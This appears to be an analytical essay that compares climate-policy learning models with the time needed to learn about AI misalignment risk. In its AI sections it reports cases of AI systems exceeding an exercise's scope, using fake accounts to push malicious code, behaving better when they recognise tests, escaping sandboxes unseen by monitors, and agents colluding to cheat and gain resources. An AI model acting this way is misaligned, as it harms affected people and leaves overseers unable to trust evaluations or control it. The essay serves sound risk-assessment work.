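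Lemoine and Rudik's results seem to conflict with this, since uncertainty alone adds only seven cents and learning adds another 65. Part of the difference probably comes from how their model treats a planner who never updates. That planner has to average over the same range of sensitivities every year, which amounts to treating each year's sensitivity as a new draw. Suppose the sensitivity is either 2 or 4 °C, with equal probability. If it is drawn once, there is a 50% chance of living with 4 °C for ever. If it is redrawn every year, the average over a century will almost certainly be close to 3 °C, and the risk nearly disappears. A planner who updates knows that a bad value would persist. If this is right, some of the 65 cents comes from recognizing that persistence rather than from learning itself, and the two studies mostly agree. Both find that a planner who is uncertain and expects to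 learn should set a higher tax than one who is certain, by 21% in Jensen and Traeger's model and 9% in Lemoine and Rudik's.

Lemoine and Rudik also give reasons why expecting to learn could raise the tax. A warm decade would be evidence of a high sensitivity, so the planner would face more warming and a worse forecast at the same time. Bad news is also harder to cope with on a planet that is already warm, so emitting less today makes it easier to handle whatever the planner later finds out.

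Karp and Zhang (2006), in *Regulation with anticipated learning about environmental damages*, reached the opposite conclusion. In their model, a regulator knows how much greenhouse gas is in the air but not how much economic damage it does. Expecting to learn about the damage lowers the best emissions cut in the first decade by 16–20%. They explain that being able to respond later limits the harm if the news is bad, so it affects today's decision much as a more optimistic forecast would.

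A small calculation shows how learning lowers the expected cost of emitting today. Let G be the slope at which the damage from each extra ton rises with the amount in the air, and let the cost of each extra ton of cuts rise with a slope of 1. A planner who knows G responds to an inherited ton by cutting more, which makes the ton's cost proportional to G/(1 + G). If G is equally likely to be 0.5 or 1.5, the cost is 0.33 or 0.60, averaging 0.47. A planner who never learns has to respond as though G were 1, its average, and the expected cost is 0.50. Learning reduces the expected cost by about 7% because the planner can cut more when the damage is greater. The same logic explains Kelly and Tan's finding that learning reduces the extra cuts from 38% to 19%.

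The speed of learning explains some of the disagreement. Karp and Zhang's regulator observes the damage directly once a decade, and the prior has only as much weight as one of these observations. If a doubling of carbon dioxide actually costs 3.6% of world output and the regulator initially expects 1.33%, the amount of gas in the air still gets close to the best level within fifty years. Climate sensitivity is much harder to learn because the ocean responds slowly. But speed cannot explain all of the disagreement, since Karp and Zhang report that the effect remains significant with much noisier observations.

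Jensen and Traeger point to the quadratic costs and damages in Karp and Zhang's model and to its lack of detail about the climate and economy. The quadratic form matters because it counts a lost dollar the same whether society is rich or badly damaged. In DICE, a lost dollar matters more when people have less, so a planner has more reason to fear bad news. Karp and Zhang also leave out irreversible catastrophes, and acknowledge that including them would probably weaken their result and might reverse it. Their logic is sound for gradual damages that society can respond to easily, but the DICE studies are the better guide for climate sensitivity because warming lags behind emissions.

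Even in Karp and Zhang's model, learning matters much less than current beliefs about damages. Raising the estimated damage from 1.33% to 3.6% of world output increases the best cut in emissions by 138%, while learning reduces it by a fifth at most. They say their results do not support ignoring the danger while learning takes place. In an earlier working paper, *Bayesian Learning and the Regulation of Greenhouse Gas Emissions*, they found that the best level of emissions was not sensitive to learning about damages, but that current beliefs had an important effect.

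### Emitting more in order to learn

A larger change in the climate is easier to measure, so a planner could in principle emit more to learn faster. Lemoine and Rudik show that the value of this information is a reason for a lower carbon tax. But the extra emissions add to warming, and the faster learning makes the planner's beliefs swing more in the near future. If the loss from bad news exceeds the gain from good news, the planner may prefer to learn more gradually.

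Emitting more carbon dioxide would speed up learning, but it would also add warming. In a model like Jensen and Traeger's, the evidence in each year's temperature grows with the square of the forcing. Raising carbon dioxide by 1% from its 2018 level of 408 parts per million would increase the evidence its forcing provides each year by about 5%, which would shorten a seventy-year wait by three or four years. It would also eventually add 0.04 °C of warming if the sensitivity is 3 °C and 0.07 °C if it is 5 °C, so it would do the most harm if sensitivity turned out to be high.

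Leach suggested that a planner might cut emissions less to learn faster. Jensen and Traeger found no notable effect of this kind. Their result fits Kelly and colleagues' finding that even a year without emissions would hardly change the speed of learning. Deliberately emitting more may make sense in some models with several unknowns, but nobody has shown it to be good policy for the real climate.

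### Temperature limits and thresholds

All of these models balance the cost of cuts against the damage they prevent. Many governments have instead committed to a temperature limit, which they try to meet as cheaply as possible. Webster, Jakobovits and Norton compared the two approaches with a version of DICE in 2008 and found that the effect of learning on near-term policy depends strongly on which approach a planner adopts.

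A limit of 3 °C illustrates why. By the logarithmic rule, carbon dioxide would eventually bring 3 °C of warming at these concentrations:

| Sensitivity | Concentration that eventually brings 3 °C | Room left in 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 °C | 792 parts per million | 384 |
| 3 °C | 560 parts per million | 152 |
| 5 °C | 424 parts per million | 16 |

Hausfather forecasts that carbon dioxide would rise by an average of about 3.6 parts per million a year if the world made no effort to cut emissions. At that rate, it would reach the limit for 3 °C of warming in less than five years if climate sensitivity were 5 °C. A planner determined to stay below 3 °C could emit as usual only if the evidence would rule out a sensitivity of 5 °C within that time. Otherwise, the planner has to act as though sensitivity were 5 °C until the evidence rules it out. A planner who balances costs and damages can accept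 a small probability of exceeding 3 °C, so slow learning has less influence on the early cuts.

A strict limit also changes Kolstad's comparison. Under a 2 °C limit, a planner who learned that the sensitivity was 5 °C would want to remove carbon from the air, so the permanence of past emissions would become a real constraint.

Building up the industries that replace fossil fuels also takes time. *How Delayed Learning about Climate Uncertainty Impacts Decarbonization Investment Strategies*, a 2024 World Bank working paper by Bauer, McIsaac and Hallegatte, studies a planner who has to stay within a carbon budget but learns its size late, and who pays extra for changing course quickly. The cheapest strategy puts more of the investment early than it would if the planner knew the budget from the start, because learning late leaves a chance of very high carbon prices and early investment is a way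 to avoid them. This resembles the restriction in the two-period example that raised today's cut from 20 units to 25, although here the planner invests early because the information comes late. Under these conditions, slow learning is a good argument against waiting.

The climate may have thresholds, such as a point at which the Atlantic circulation that carries warm water north would collapse. *Uncertain climate thresholds and optimal economic growth* (Keller, Bolker and Bradford, 2004) finds that large emissions cuts may be worthwhile to avoid or delay even fairly small damages from such a collapse, including when the planner expects to learn more. But uncertainty about where the threshold lies and how much damage a collapse would do can also make the best near-term cuts smaller. One reason might be that a costly cut has a lower expected benefit if the threshold may be far away, or if the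 cut may not be enough to avoid crossing it.

Waiting for visible signs is especially risky if the climate responds late. Klaus Keller warned, according to AZoCleantech's *MOC Projections are Deeply Uncertain*, that the circulation can collapse considerably later than the collapse is triggered. If the delay were fifty years and carbon dioxide kept rising at 3.6 parts per million a year, the concentration would be 180 parts per million above the threshold by the time the collapse appeared. Keller and McInerney, in *The dynamics of learning about a climate threshold*, therefore studied whether an observation system could predict a collapse, which is more useful than detecting one already under way.

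Some thresholds may give no warning. Jensen and Traeger describe a model by Lemoine and Traeger in which people learn only that the temperatures they have already reached are safe. Each year in which they don't cross a threshold lowers the estimated danger a little, but it cannot show that the next tenth of a degree is safe.

### A consensus, and what it covers

In 2006 O'Neill and colleagues reported a clear consensus among researchers that the prospect of learning does not support postponing emissions cuts. Karp and Zhang's article from the same year is consistent with this only if "postponing" means making no cuts at all. In their model, a regulator who expects to learn should still cut emissions substantially, but by up to a fifth less than one who expects to learn nothing. The consensus is a sound reply to people who would do nothing until the science is settled, but it does not mean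 that the prospect of learning should never make early policy looser.

More recent work has not settled whether the prospect of learning justifies stricter or weaker climate policy now. Jensen and Traeger (2021), in *Pricing Climate Risk*, found that the ability to respond to later observations reduces the extra carbon tax that uncertainty justifies. Karp and Zhang described the same effect in a less general setting.

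*Structure, Shocks, and Speed*, a 2025 paper by Jensen and Traeger, gives a formula for the carbon price when a planner expects to learn about climate sensitivity. The formula separates two effects. Learning narrows the range of possible sensitivities over time, which lowers the extra tax. But it also shifts the planner's best estimate unpredictably, and the prospect of these shifts raises the tax. Jensen and Traeger show that models which seem to treat learning similarly can produce very different taxes. It is therefore risky to rely on the sign of the learning effect from any single model, including their own from 2013.

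## What would a learning-time model for AI risk have to assume?

A climate learning model has six parts: an unknown quantity, an equation that connects it to observations, a noise level, a prior, a learning criterion and a clock. A similar model for AI risk would need a counterpart to each. Suppose the model covers misalignment risk, the risk that AI systems cause a catastrophe by acting against the intentions of the people who build and use them. The natural unknown is then the hazard rate, the probability of such a catastrophe per year or per unit of use.

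| Part | Kelly and Tan's climate model | A candidate for AI |
|---|---|---|
| Unknown | The fraction of warmth carried over each year, which fixes the sensitivity | The hazard rate |
| Equation | The planet's energy balance | An assumed link from tests and minor incidents to catastrophe |
| Noise | Weather | Chance differences between runs of the same system |
| Prior | A survey of physical climate models | Expert judgement |
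| Criterion | Within 5% of the truth, or rejecting the tail | Rejecting hazard rates above a tolerable level |
| Clock | Years | Years, amount of use, or systems released |

The equation is the hardest part of the model to specify. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control, and that it is hard to bound the risk with confidence even over a few months. The closest substitute for an equation is a chain of claims like the one in the *Risk Report* (2026) from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. The report argues that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that unknown, severe and pervasive misalignment is very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably mitigate much of the remaining danger.

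A modeller could attach a probability to each claim, but would also have to allow for the chance that the whole chain is wrong. As in the climate case, that doubt limits how far evidence can lower the probability of the worst outcomes. If someone starts with a 10% probability of an intolerable hazard and thinks there is a 50% chance that the chain is useless as evidence, no amount of reassuring data can bring the probability of that hazard below about 5%.

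The hazard rate also combines what a system can do with what it tends to do. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the company's conclusion that the risk was low for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Their best guess was that the conclusion was right as of July 2026, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, and less because of alignment training or safeguards. A system that is harmless because it is weak and one that is harmless because it is well aligned can have the same clean record until both become more capable, much as climates C and D had nearly identical early records.

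Priors differ more for AI risk than for climate, where most of the disagreement is about a few degrees. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026) looks back on a book whose subtitle says that superhuman AI would kill us all. Anthropic's "low" covers present models, so it does not directly contradict this claim, but the two sides have no physical theory from which to derive a common prior.

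Tail rejection is a more sensible criterion than full learning, because few decisions depend on whether a hazard rate is 0.010% or 0.011% a year. But the level to reject must be fixed in advance, because the learning time is undefined if that level can change as evidence comes in. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risks from the models of July 2026 were low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Anthropic also revised its threshold for automated AI research in the risk report under review.

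The model would also have to specify whose learning it describes. Anyone can download the global temperature record, but the most useful evidence about AI often belongs to the developer. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators had found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. Much of the redacted material also had several plausible interpretations. A company, an evaluator and the public would therefore meet the same criterion at different times, and the public might never meet it.

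### What researchers can do with an AI system but not with the Earth

Researchers have good reasons to expect to learn about AI risk faster than about climate sensitivity. They can copy an AI system, run it again, change it and read what it did, while climate scientists have only one Earth and can observe each year only once.

Rerunning a test reduces the noise in its results. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, gave Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model went beyond the scope of the exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. That is a rate of 21%, with a 95% interval of about 11 to 35%. Ten times as many runs with the same rate would narrow the interval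 to about 17 to 25%. Kelly and Tan's observer would need ten times as many years at constant warming to gain as much precision, whereas more runs of the exercise take computing time.

Experiments can separate unknowns that a passive record can't. A sudden doubling of greenhouse gases would quickly distinguish climate A from climate B, but nobody can run that experiment. AI researchers can run the equivalent whenever they like by switching off safeguards, changing the instructions or giving a model new tools. They can also deliberately train a misaligned model and check whether their tests detect the misalignment. Anthropic uses experience with such adversarially designed training as one of its arguments. Such a test is better than a perfect-model experiment because the researchers still know the true answer, but the system they study is real.

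The records are also unusually complete. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had got into other organisations' systems without permission. An automated first stage flagged 9.2 million transcripts, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents the company already knew about and no others as serious. One of the four dated from January 2026, but the company found it only in August. Old transcripts can therefore still provide new evidence, as old climate data did when scientists reanalysed them.

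AI testing also has nothing quite like the slow response of the deep ocean, because a test run gives its result when it ends. Researchers can probably learn how a particular model behaves in reproducible situations thousands of times faster than climate scientists can learn the sensitivity. But the hazard rate also depends on future models and on situations that nobody can safely reproduce, and the assumptions borrowed from climate models need defending for those cases.

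### An unknown that keeps changing

Climate learning models treat the sensitivity as a constant. This is only roughly true, as the pattern effect shows, but AI systems change every few months, unlike the physics of carbon dioxide. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, notes that the company's rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings rose from "very low" to "low" between two successive reports. It also notes that the best task-based tests for automated research had saturated, meaning that models now score too close to the top for the tests to measure further progress. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) likewise concludes that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

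A small drift can prevent full learning altogether. In Kelly and Tan's equation, full learning took 117 years at a constant 1 °C of warming. If b₁ also wanders at random by a typical 0.001 a year, each new observation has to make up for the small uncertainty added by the latest change. The standard deviation of the observer's belief then levels off at about 0.0105, slightly above the 0.0101 that the criterion requires, so full learning never happens.

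If the quantity being estimated changes in a known pattern, the observer can add that change to the model as another unknown. Learning then takes longer but is still possible. A sudden jump is worse because it biases the estimate, leaving the observer confident in a value that fits the earlier data but no longer applies. Anthropic lists sudden changes with scale among the limitations of its risk assessment. Yet one of its arguments against hidden misalignment is its experience with earlier models, which is useful only if the new models resemble the old ones in the relevant way.

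### Warnings short of a catastrophe

Kelly and Tan's planner can rule out a climate disaster without experiencing one, because the feedback that would cause it also affects ordinary years. For AI, a planner would have to learn from precursors, which are lesser events that provide evidence about the probability of a catastrophe. The four incidents that Anthropic found may be precursors. In each, Claude was working on a cybersecurity exercise that its instructions described as a simulation without internet access, but a misconfiguration had given Claude access to the open internet.

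Turning these incidents into a rate requires choosing what to divide them by. Four incidents in 481 million transcripts is one in 120 million. But three of them came from a scan of about 141,000 transcripts in which Anthropic believed Claude could have had internet access. That is one in 47,000, a rate about 2,500 times as high. Both rates are valid, but they measure different things, and a forecast would have to state how often future systems will be in a position to do similar damage.

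The observer must also know what fraction of precursors would grow into a catastrophe. A record without catastrophes does little more than rule out the highest values. Precursors greatly shorten the learning time if they have mostly the same causes as catastrophes. The less the causes overlap, the slower the learning, and with no overlap only a catastrophe would be informative. Imperfect detection can also bias the estimate. Anthropic's first scan missed one of the four incidents. Such misses would matter little if they were random, but a great deal if the systems best at hiding were also the most dangerous.

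### When the system recognises the test

A thermometer does not change the weather. An AI model, by contrast, may recognise that it is being tested and behave better than it otherwise would. The signal equation then has an extra term. If a model always behaves well in tests that it recognises, and otherwise acts as it would in real use,

misbehaviour seen in tests = real rate × (1 − share of tests recognised)

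Suppose a model's real rate of misbehaviour is 20%, but it recognises three quarters of the tests and behaves well in those. The measured rate is then 5%. After 1,000 runs, the 95% interval is roughly 4 to 6%, and because the error is a bias, further runs only narrow the interval around the wrong value. A model that misbehaves in 5% of cases and never recognises a test would produce the same results.

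This ambiguity has already arisen. In AISI's hacking exercise, Mythos 5 used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. Newer models have since behaved better, but XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about why. The newer models may be better trained, or they may be more aware of being evaluated. A falling rate of misbehaviour fits both explanations, so the observer needs other evidence, such as results from more realistic tests or from a model altered so that it no longer recognises when it is being tested.

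Monitoring AI systems while they work would provide useful evidence, but *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, an AISI report by Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026), finds that many of the properties that let monitors catch an AI agent's bad behaviour are weakening, some faster than AISI expected. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of the figures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved, without writing out any working, mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the limit for earlier models was about six minutes. A monitor that reads a model's written reasoning therefore has less evidence to use.

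In another of AISI's experiments, researchers asked models to break out of a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what a program can reach, while a monitor watched only their actions. In the weakest sandbox, 45% of the attempts by Claude Mythos 5.2 succeeded without an alert, compared with under 15% for earlier models. These percentages exclude runs in which the model refused to try. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64% of runs, so it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. AISI tested a pre-release version with its safeguards off, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated steps. The result therefore shows what a willing model could do, but is weak evidence of how often models try. In a learning-time model, missed escapes would only add noise and lengthen learning if they were random, but would make the most capable systems look safer than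 they are if the monitor mainly missed those systems.

### Shared errors and a missing observer

The rule that each observation adds to the precision assumes that errors are independent. Runs of one AI model are fairly independent if the question is how that model behaves, but much less so if the question is how AI systems in general behave, because every copy has the same flaws. If the outcomes of *n* runs have a correlation of ρ, they are worth about *n*/(1 + (*n* − 1)ρ) independent runs. With a correlation of 0.1, a thousand runs and a million runs are each worth about ten. Testing more copies then hardly helps, so learning should be measured by the number of different systems observed. An observer who ignores the correlation becomes overconfident, because their uncertainty shrinks faster than the evidence justifies.

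All four of Anthropic's incidents occurred in exercises built by the same outside partner, so they may amount to fewer than four independent warnings. Agents can also influence one another. Yudkowsky and colleagues, campaigners with a strong view of the danger, describe groups of AI agents in the summer of 2026 that coordinated to cheat on tasks and gain resources, and that debated and pressured one another. If agents do act together, tests of one agent at a time miss behaviour that only groups produce.

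Climate models also assume that the observer survives, as Kelly and Tan's planner does in every run. With a hazard of 2% a year, only 36% of histories would reach year 50 without a catastrophe. If a catastrophe killed everyone or ended research, many histories would stop before anyone had met the criterion, and the average learning time over all histories would be undefined. Averaging over only the surviving histories would give a biased estimate, because histories with a low hazard are more likely to survive. The problem depends on how bad the catastrophe is, since less extreme catastrophes leave someone to record them.

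### Economic models that already include learning

Economists have built models in which society learns about harms from AI while deciding how fast to adopt it. The unknown in Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, is whether a disaster will come at all. By a disaster they mean that the technology turns out to have many harmful uses, such as disinformation or cyberattacks. If it is coming, it arrives at a constant rate λ, and the only signal is the time that has passed without it. The belief μ that there will be a disaster changes according to

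dμ/dt = −λ × μ × (1 − μ)

This means the odds of a disaster shrink at the rate λ. If λ is 10% a year, they halve about every seven years, however widely society uses the technology.

The planner can adopt AI sector by sector, but some sectors will be unable to switch back after a disaster. The planner therefore does best to start with the sectors where the damage would be smallest and add others as a disaster comes to seem less likely. Adoption is usually slow at first and then accelerates. Private firms adopt too quickly if they bear only part of the damage. Acemoglu and Lensman suggest taxes that differ between sectors or, where those are impractical, keeping AI out of the most dangerous sectors until the risk is low enough.

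In an example with invented numbers, the planner's choice depends strongly on the believed probability of disaster. Suppose the new technology currently produces 11% more than the old one, λ is 10% a year, and each sector has an even chance of being unable to switch back. The planner discounts the future at 5% a year, and the old technology improves by 1% a year. At a 10% probability of disaster, the planner uses the new technology nowhere. At 5%, the planner uses it wherever the damage would be less than about 1.5 times its output if it improves by 2% a year, or less than about 1.2 times if it improves by 4%. Faster progress calls for more caution here because the damage grows with the technology's capabilities, and because a short delay gives up little when most of the benefits lie far in the future.

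Acemoglu and Lensman assume that the damage from a disaster grows with capability but that its arrival rate stays constant. If more capable systems are also more likely to cause a disaster, early years without one are weaker evidence about later years, and the planner in their model becomes optimistic too soon. The model also includes no precursors to the disaster and assumes that the planner survives to manage the aftermath.

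Gans (2024), in *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, changes the clock from time to use. There are two periods. If AI is harmful, the chance of discovering this in the first period equals the rate of adoption, *x*, so full adoption settles the question and no adoption teaches nothing. When no harm appears, the probability of harm falls from μ to

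μ(1 − *x*) / (μ(1 − *x*) + 1 − μ)

If the probability starts at 30%, adopting AI at half the possible scale without seeing any harm lowers it to 18%. Gans contrasts this with what he calls "lab learning", Acemoglu and Lensman's assumption that evidence arrives without adoption.

The next table compares the two assumptions in Gans's two-period model. Each unit of AI use brings a benefit of 1 and, if AI is harmful, damage of 3. The second period counts 90% as much as the first, and lab learning has a 50% chance of revealing a real harm. (The results come from solving the model directly, because the January 2024 manuscript has slips in two of its formulas.)

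| Can adoption be reversed? | Source of learning | Best first-period adoption if harm is 30% likely | Best first-period adoption if harm is 40% likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Use | 100% | 100% |
| Yes | Laboratory | 100% | None yet |
| No | Use | 59% | None, ever |
| No | Laboratory | None yet | None yet |

"None yet" means waiting for the laboratory's answer and then adopting fully if no harm has appeared. With irreversible adoption and a 30% probability of harm, the best policy changes from using AI at 59% of full scale to not using it at all, purely because the evidence comes from the laboratory instead of from use. In the version published in 2025, Gans kept the conclusion that learning from use generally favours faster adoption, especially if adoption is reversible. Economic Policy's *Learning about potential harms from artificial intelligence* concludes that the case for a pause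 depends on learning during it.

Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023), in *Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, find that an unregulated market is unlikely to handle AI's risks in the way that is best for society. Gans describes the learning in their model as "beta testing", which gives a signal before real adoption. Beta testing is closer to how developers work than either of the two extremes.

Gans is mainly concerned with harms like job losses, misinformation and threats to cybersecurity. His argument for faster adoption applies poorly to an irreversible catastrophe, unless wider use produces precursors of it first. In practice, people learn about AI risk from both testing and public use. The incidents at AISI and Anthropic happened during testing, but when METR (2026) reviewed a report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, it based its confidence partly on weeks of public use without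 a major incident. During a pause in new releases, developers could keep testing unreleased models but would get no evidence from public use of them.

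## How long could learning about AI risk take under different assumptions?

Learning about AI risk could take centuries if the only evidence is that no catastrophe has happened yet, but less than five years if catastrophes usually come after warning signs. These figures use invented hazard rates, but the arithmetic is standard because engineers in other fields have long had to show that dangerous failures are rare.

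### Showing that a failure is rare

If a system fails with probability *p* per run, the chance that it runs *n* times without failing is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which drops to 5% when *n* is about 3/*p*. So *n* runs without a failure rule out failure rates above 3/*n* with 95% confidence. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it is a form of tail rejection. It takes about 3,000 clean runs to show that a failure happens less than once in 1,000 runs, and about three billion to show that it happens less than once in a billion.

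Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, applied a Bayesian version to software in passenger aircraft, where the usual requirement is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. An observer who starts with no opinion about the failure rate, and then sees t₀ hours without a failure, should expect the system to last another t hours with probability

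t₀ / (t₀ + t)

When t equals t₀, this probability is one half. To have an even chance of another billion hours, the observer must already have seen a billion hours, or about 114,000 years of running on a single machine.

A favourable prior can shorten the wait, but most of the confidence then comes from the prior rather than from testing. In the simplest version of their formula, such a prior counts as a number of failure-free hours already observed. Someone who wants an even chance of a million hours without failure, and can test for only 1,000, needs a prior equivalent to 999,000 failure-free hours. Confidence that advanced AI is extremely safe would likewise have to come mostly from something other than its short record.

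Littlewood and Strigini suggest designing the surrounding system so that it doesn't depend on near-perfect software. British guidelines for nuclear plants at the time told assessors never to assume that safety-critical software failed less than once in 10,000 demands. If two independent safeguards each failed that rarely, both would fail together once in 100 million demands. By the rule of three, checking each safeguard at that level takes 30,000 trials without a failure, while checking the pair directly takes 300 million. But Littlewood and Strigini warn that separately written programs tend to fail on the same difficult inputs. An AI model and its AI monitor could well share blind spots too.

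### What driverless cars have shown

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock asked how far self-driving cars would have to travel to prove that they were safe. American drivers caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles at the time. By the rule of three, a self-driving fleet would have to travel 275 million miles without a death to show that it does no worse. A test fleet of 100 cars, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour, would take 12.5 years to cover that distance.

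Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026. Three months earlier the total was just over 220 million (Waymo, 2026), so the fleet drives about 200 million miles a year, nine times as many as Kalra and Paddock's hypothetical fleet. The next table uses their formulas, and its 5% row applies them to a stricter goal.

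| What the fleet has to show | Miles needed | Time for the 100-car fleet | Time at Waymo's 2026 pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death rate no higher than for human drivers (if nobody dies) | 275 million | 12.5 years | 1.4 years |
| Death rate to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 400 years | 44 years |
| Death rate 20% lower than for human drivers | 11 billion | 518 years | 57 years |
| Death rate to within 5% | 141 billion | 6,400 years | 700 years |

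Rejecting the tail is again far quicker than full learning. The last column also shows how much the wait in years depends on the amount of use. Unlike learning from temperature readings, learning by use exposes the public to the risk while the miles accumulate.

Waymo probably passed 275 million miles in July 2026, but that would be enough evidence only if nobody had died. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Waymo does not report fatal crashes separately and says it still has too few miles for a statistically significant result on them.

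When less severe crashes are included, however, Waymo's cars have had 82% fewer crashes with injuries than human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same areas, and 95% fewer with serious injuries or deaths. TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026) reports that an independent study found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo's cars and 4.06 for human drivers.

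Injury crashes are precursors of deadly ones, but forecasts based on a precursor can mislead. Waymo's figures imply about 183 injury crashes, of which three, or one in 61, were serious. For human drivers, the ratio is about one in 18. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's injury crashes would have predicted about ten serious crashes. That forecast would have overestimated the danger, but others like it could underestimate it.

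These data also cover only surface streets. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that on 11 November California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways as an "imminent hazard". Three of them had driven into a closed construction zone, although Waymo had taken corrective action after similar incidents in May, and nobody was hurt. Bryan Reimer, who studies automated vehicles at MIT, told Sataua that the software and vehicles change constantly, which makes past miles hard to interpret. Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because splitting them up would leave too few for firm conclusions.

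*Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a message on a mailing list for safety engineers, criticizes Kalra and Paddock's approach. It argues that nobody would put a car on the road without abundant precautions, so it is better to ask how much the driving adds to the confidence people already had. This argument is fair for cars, because their makers can test brakes and sensors against well-understood physics. It helps less with misalignment, because experts disagree so much about the prior.

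### Case 1: only a catastrophe is informative

The three cases that follow are illustrations, not estimates. In the first, the yearly probability of an AI catastrophe is either 1% or 0.01%, and an observer considers both equally likely. The only evidence is whether a catastrophe has happened. The observer wants odds of 20 to 1 in favour of the lower probability before relaxing.

A year without a catastrophe has a probability of 0.9999 under the low hazard and 0.99 under the high one, so each quiet year multiplies the odds by 0.9999/0.99, or about 1.01. Reaching 20 to 1 takes

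ln 20 / ln(0.9999/0.99) = 301 years

If the hazard really is 1%, there is a 95% chance of a catastrophe within those 301 years. There is almost no way to learn that the hazard is high except by suffering a catastrophe.

Raising both hazards tenfold, to 10% and 0.1%, shortens the wait to 29 years but leaves the chance of a catastrophe during it at 95%. This follows from the rule of three, which implies that ruling out a hazard takes about three times as long as the hazard would take, on average, to cause a catastrophe. Better statistics cannot change this, because the observer has only one history to study.

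A different prior helps only a little. An observer who starts with a 20% probability on the high hazard reaches odds of 20 to 1 against it after 162 years, and one who starts at 80% needs 440 years.

### Case 2: catastrophes give warning

Now suppose that catastrophes happen only by way of precursors, and that one precursor year in fifty ends in catastrophe. A hazard of 1% then means a 50% chance of a precursor each year, and a hazard of 0.01% means a 0.5% chance. A year without a precursor multiplies the odds in favour of the low hazard by 0.995/0.5, or 1.99:

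ln 20 / ln 1.99 = 4.4 years

If the hazard is high, there is a 95% chance of a precursor and only a 4% chance of a catastrophe within that time. A single precursor is also strong evidence that the hazard is high, because it is 100 times as probable if the hazard is high as if it is low.

All of this assumes that the observer knows the two precursor rates. If the dangerous world produced precursors in only 10% of years, the wait would be 30 years. An observer who wrongly believed the rate was 50% would stop worrying after 4.4 quiet years, and would have a 63% chance of seeing that many even if the world were dangerous.

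A catastrophe that comes without warning is a worse problem for learning. If the observer thinks a 1% hazard has some chance of producing no more precursors than the safe world does, quiet years provide little evidence against that version of the hazard.

| Chance that a high hazard gives no warning | Quiet years needed for 20 to 1 |
|---|---|
| 0% | 4.4 |
| 5% | 8 |
| 10% | 69 |
| 20% | 138 |

The jump between 5% and 10% occurs because quiet years soon rule out the dangerous world that gives warnings, and the odds then stay near 10 to 1. Further evidence can come only from the absence of catastrophe, which accumulates as slowly as in the first case. A doubt of 10% does not seem excessive for AI, because a capable system might hide its intentions until it could act on them.

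The assumed ratio of fifty precursors to one catastrophe matters just as much. If the four incidents that Anthropic found in its own records were precursors in this sense, even one of them would be strong evidence for the high hazard. But nobody has shown that one in fifty such incidents would grow into a catastrophe. The true fraction could be thousands of times smaller, in which case the incidents would be only weak evidence about whether the hazard is high or low.

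### Case 3: the unknown drifts

In the third case, the observer can measure the risk directly but it changes between measurements. Each measurement has a noise variance of *s*, and the true value drifts with a variance of *q* per period. If the observer's variance is V after one measurement, it grows to V + *q* before the next one, which then reduces it to

(V + *q*) × *s* / (V + *q* + *s*)

Learning stops when the reduction only cancels the growth. Setting this expression equal to V gives V² + *q*V − *qs* = 0, and so

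V = (−*q* + √(*q*² + 4*qs*)) / 2

An observer who starts out uncertain never gets below this variance, no matter how many measurements follow. If the criterion for learning requires a smaller variance, the observer never meets it.

Suppose we want to learn how often a model misbehaves in a particular way, and each new release gets one test, which typically misses the true rate by a factor of two (a standard deviation of about 0.3 on a log10 scale). If the true rate doesn't drift, twelve tests would be enough to estimate it to within a factor of 1.5 with 95% confidence. If it does drift, the limits on precision are as follows.

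| Typical change between releases | Best possible 95% range for the current model | Best possible 95% range for the next model |
|---|---|---|
| None | Narrows without limit | Narrows without limit |
| A factor of 1.26 | Within a factor of 2.1 | Within a factor of 2.3 |
| A factor of 2 | Within a factor of 2.9 | Within a factor of 5.6 |

To reach the factor of 1.5 at all, the typical change between releases would have to be below about 7%.

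Real changes appear to be much larger. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) compares forecasts with the misbehaviour that AI models later showed in use. In 11 of the 20 categories it could compare with the previous model, the rate of misbehaviour changed by at least a factor of 1.5. If such changes follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the typical change is about a factor of two, as in the last row of the table. Part of that may be measurement error, so the true drift could be smaller.

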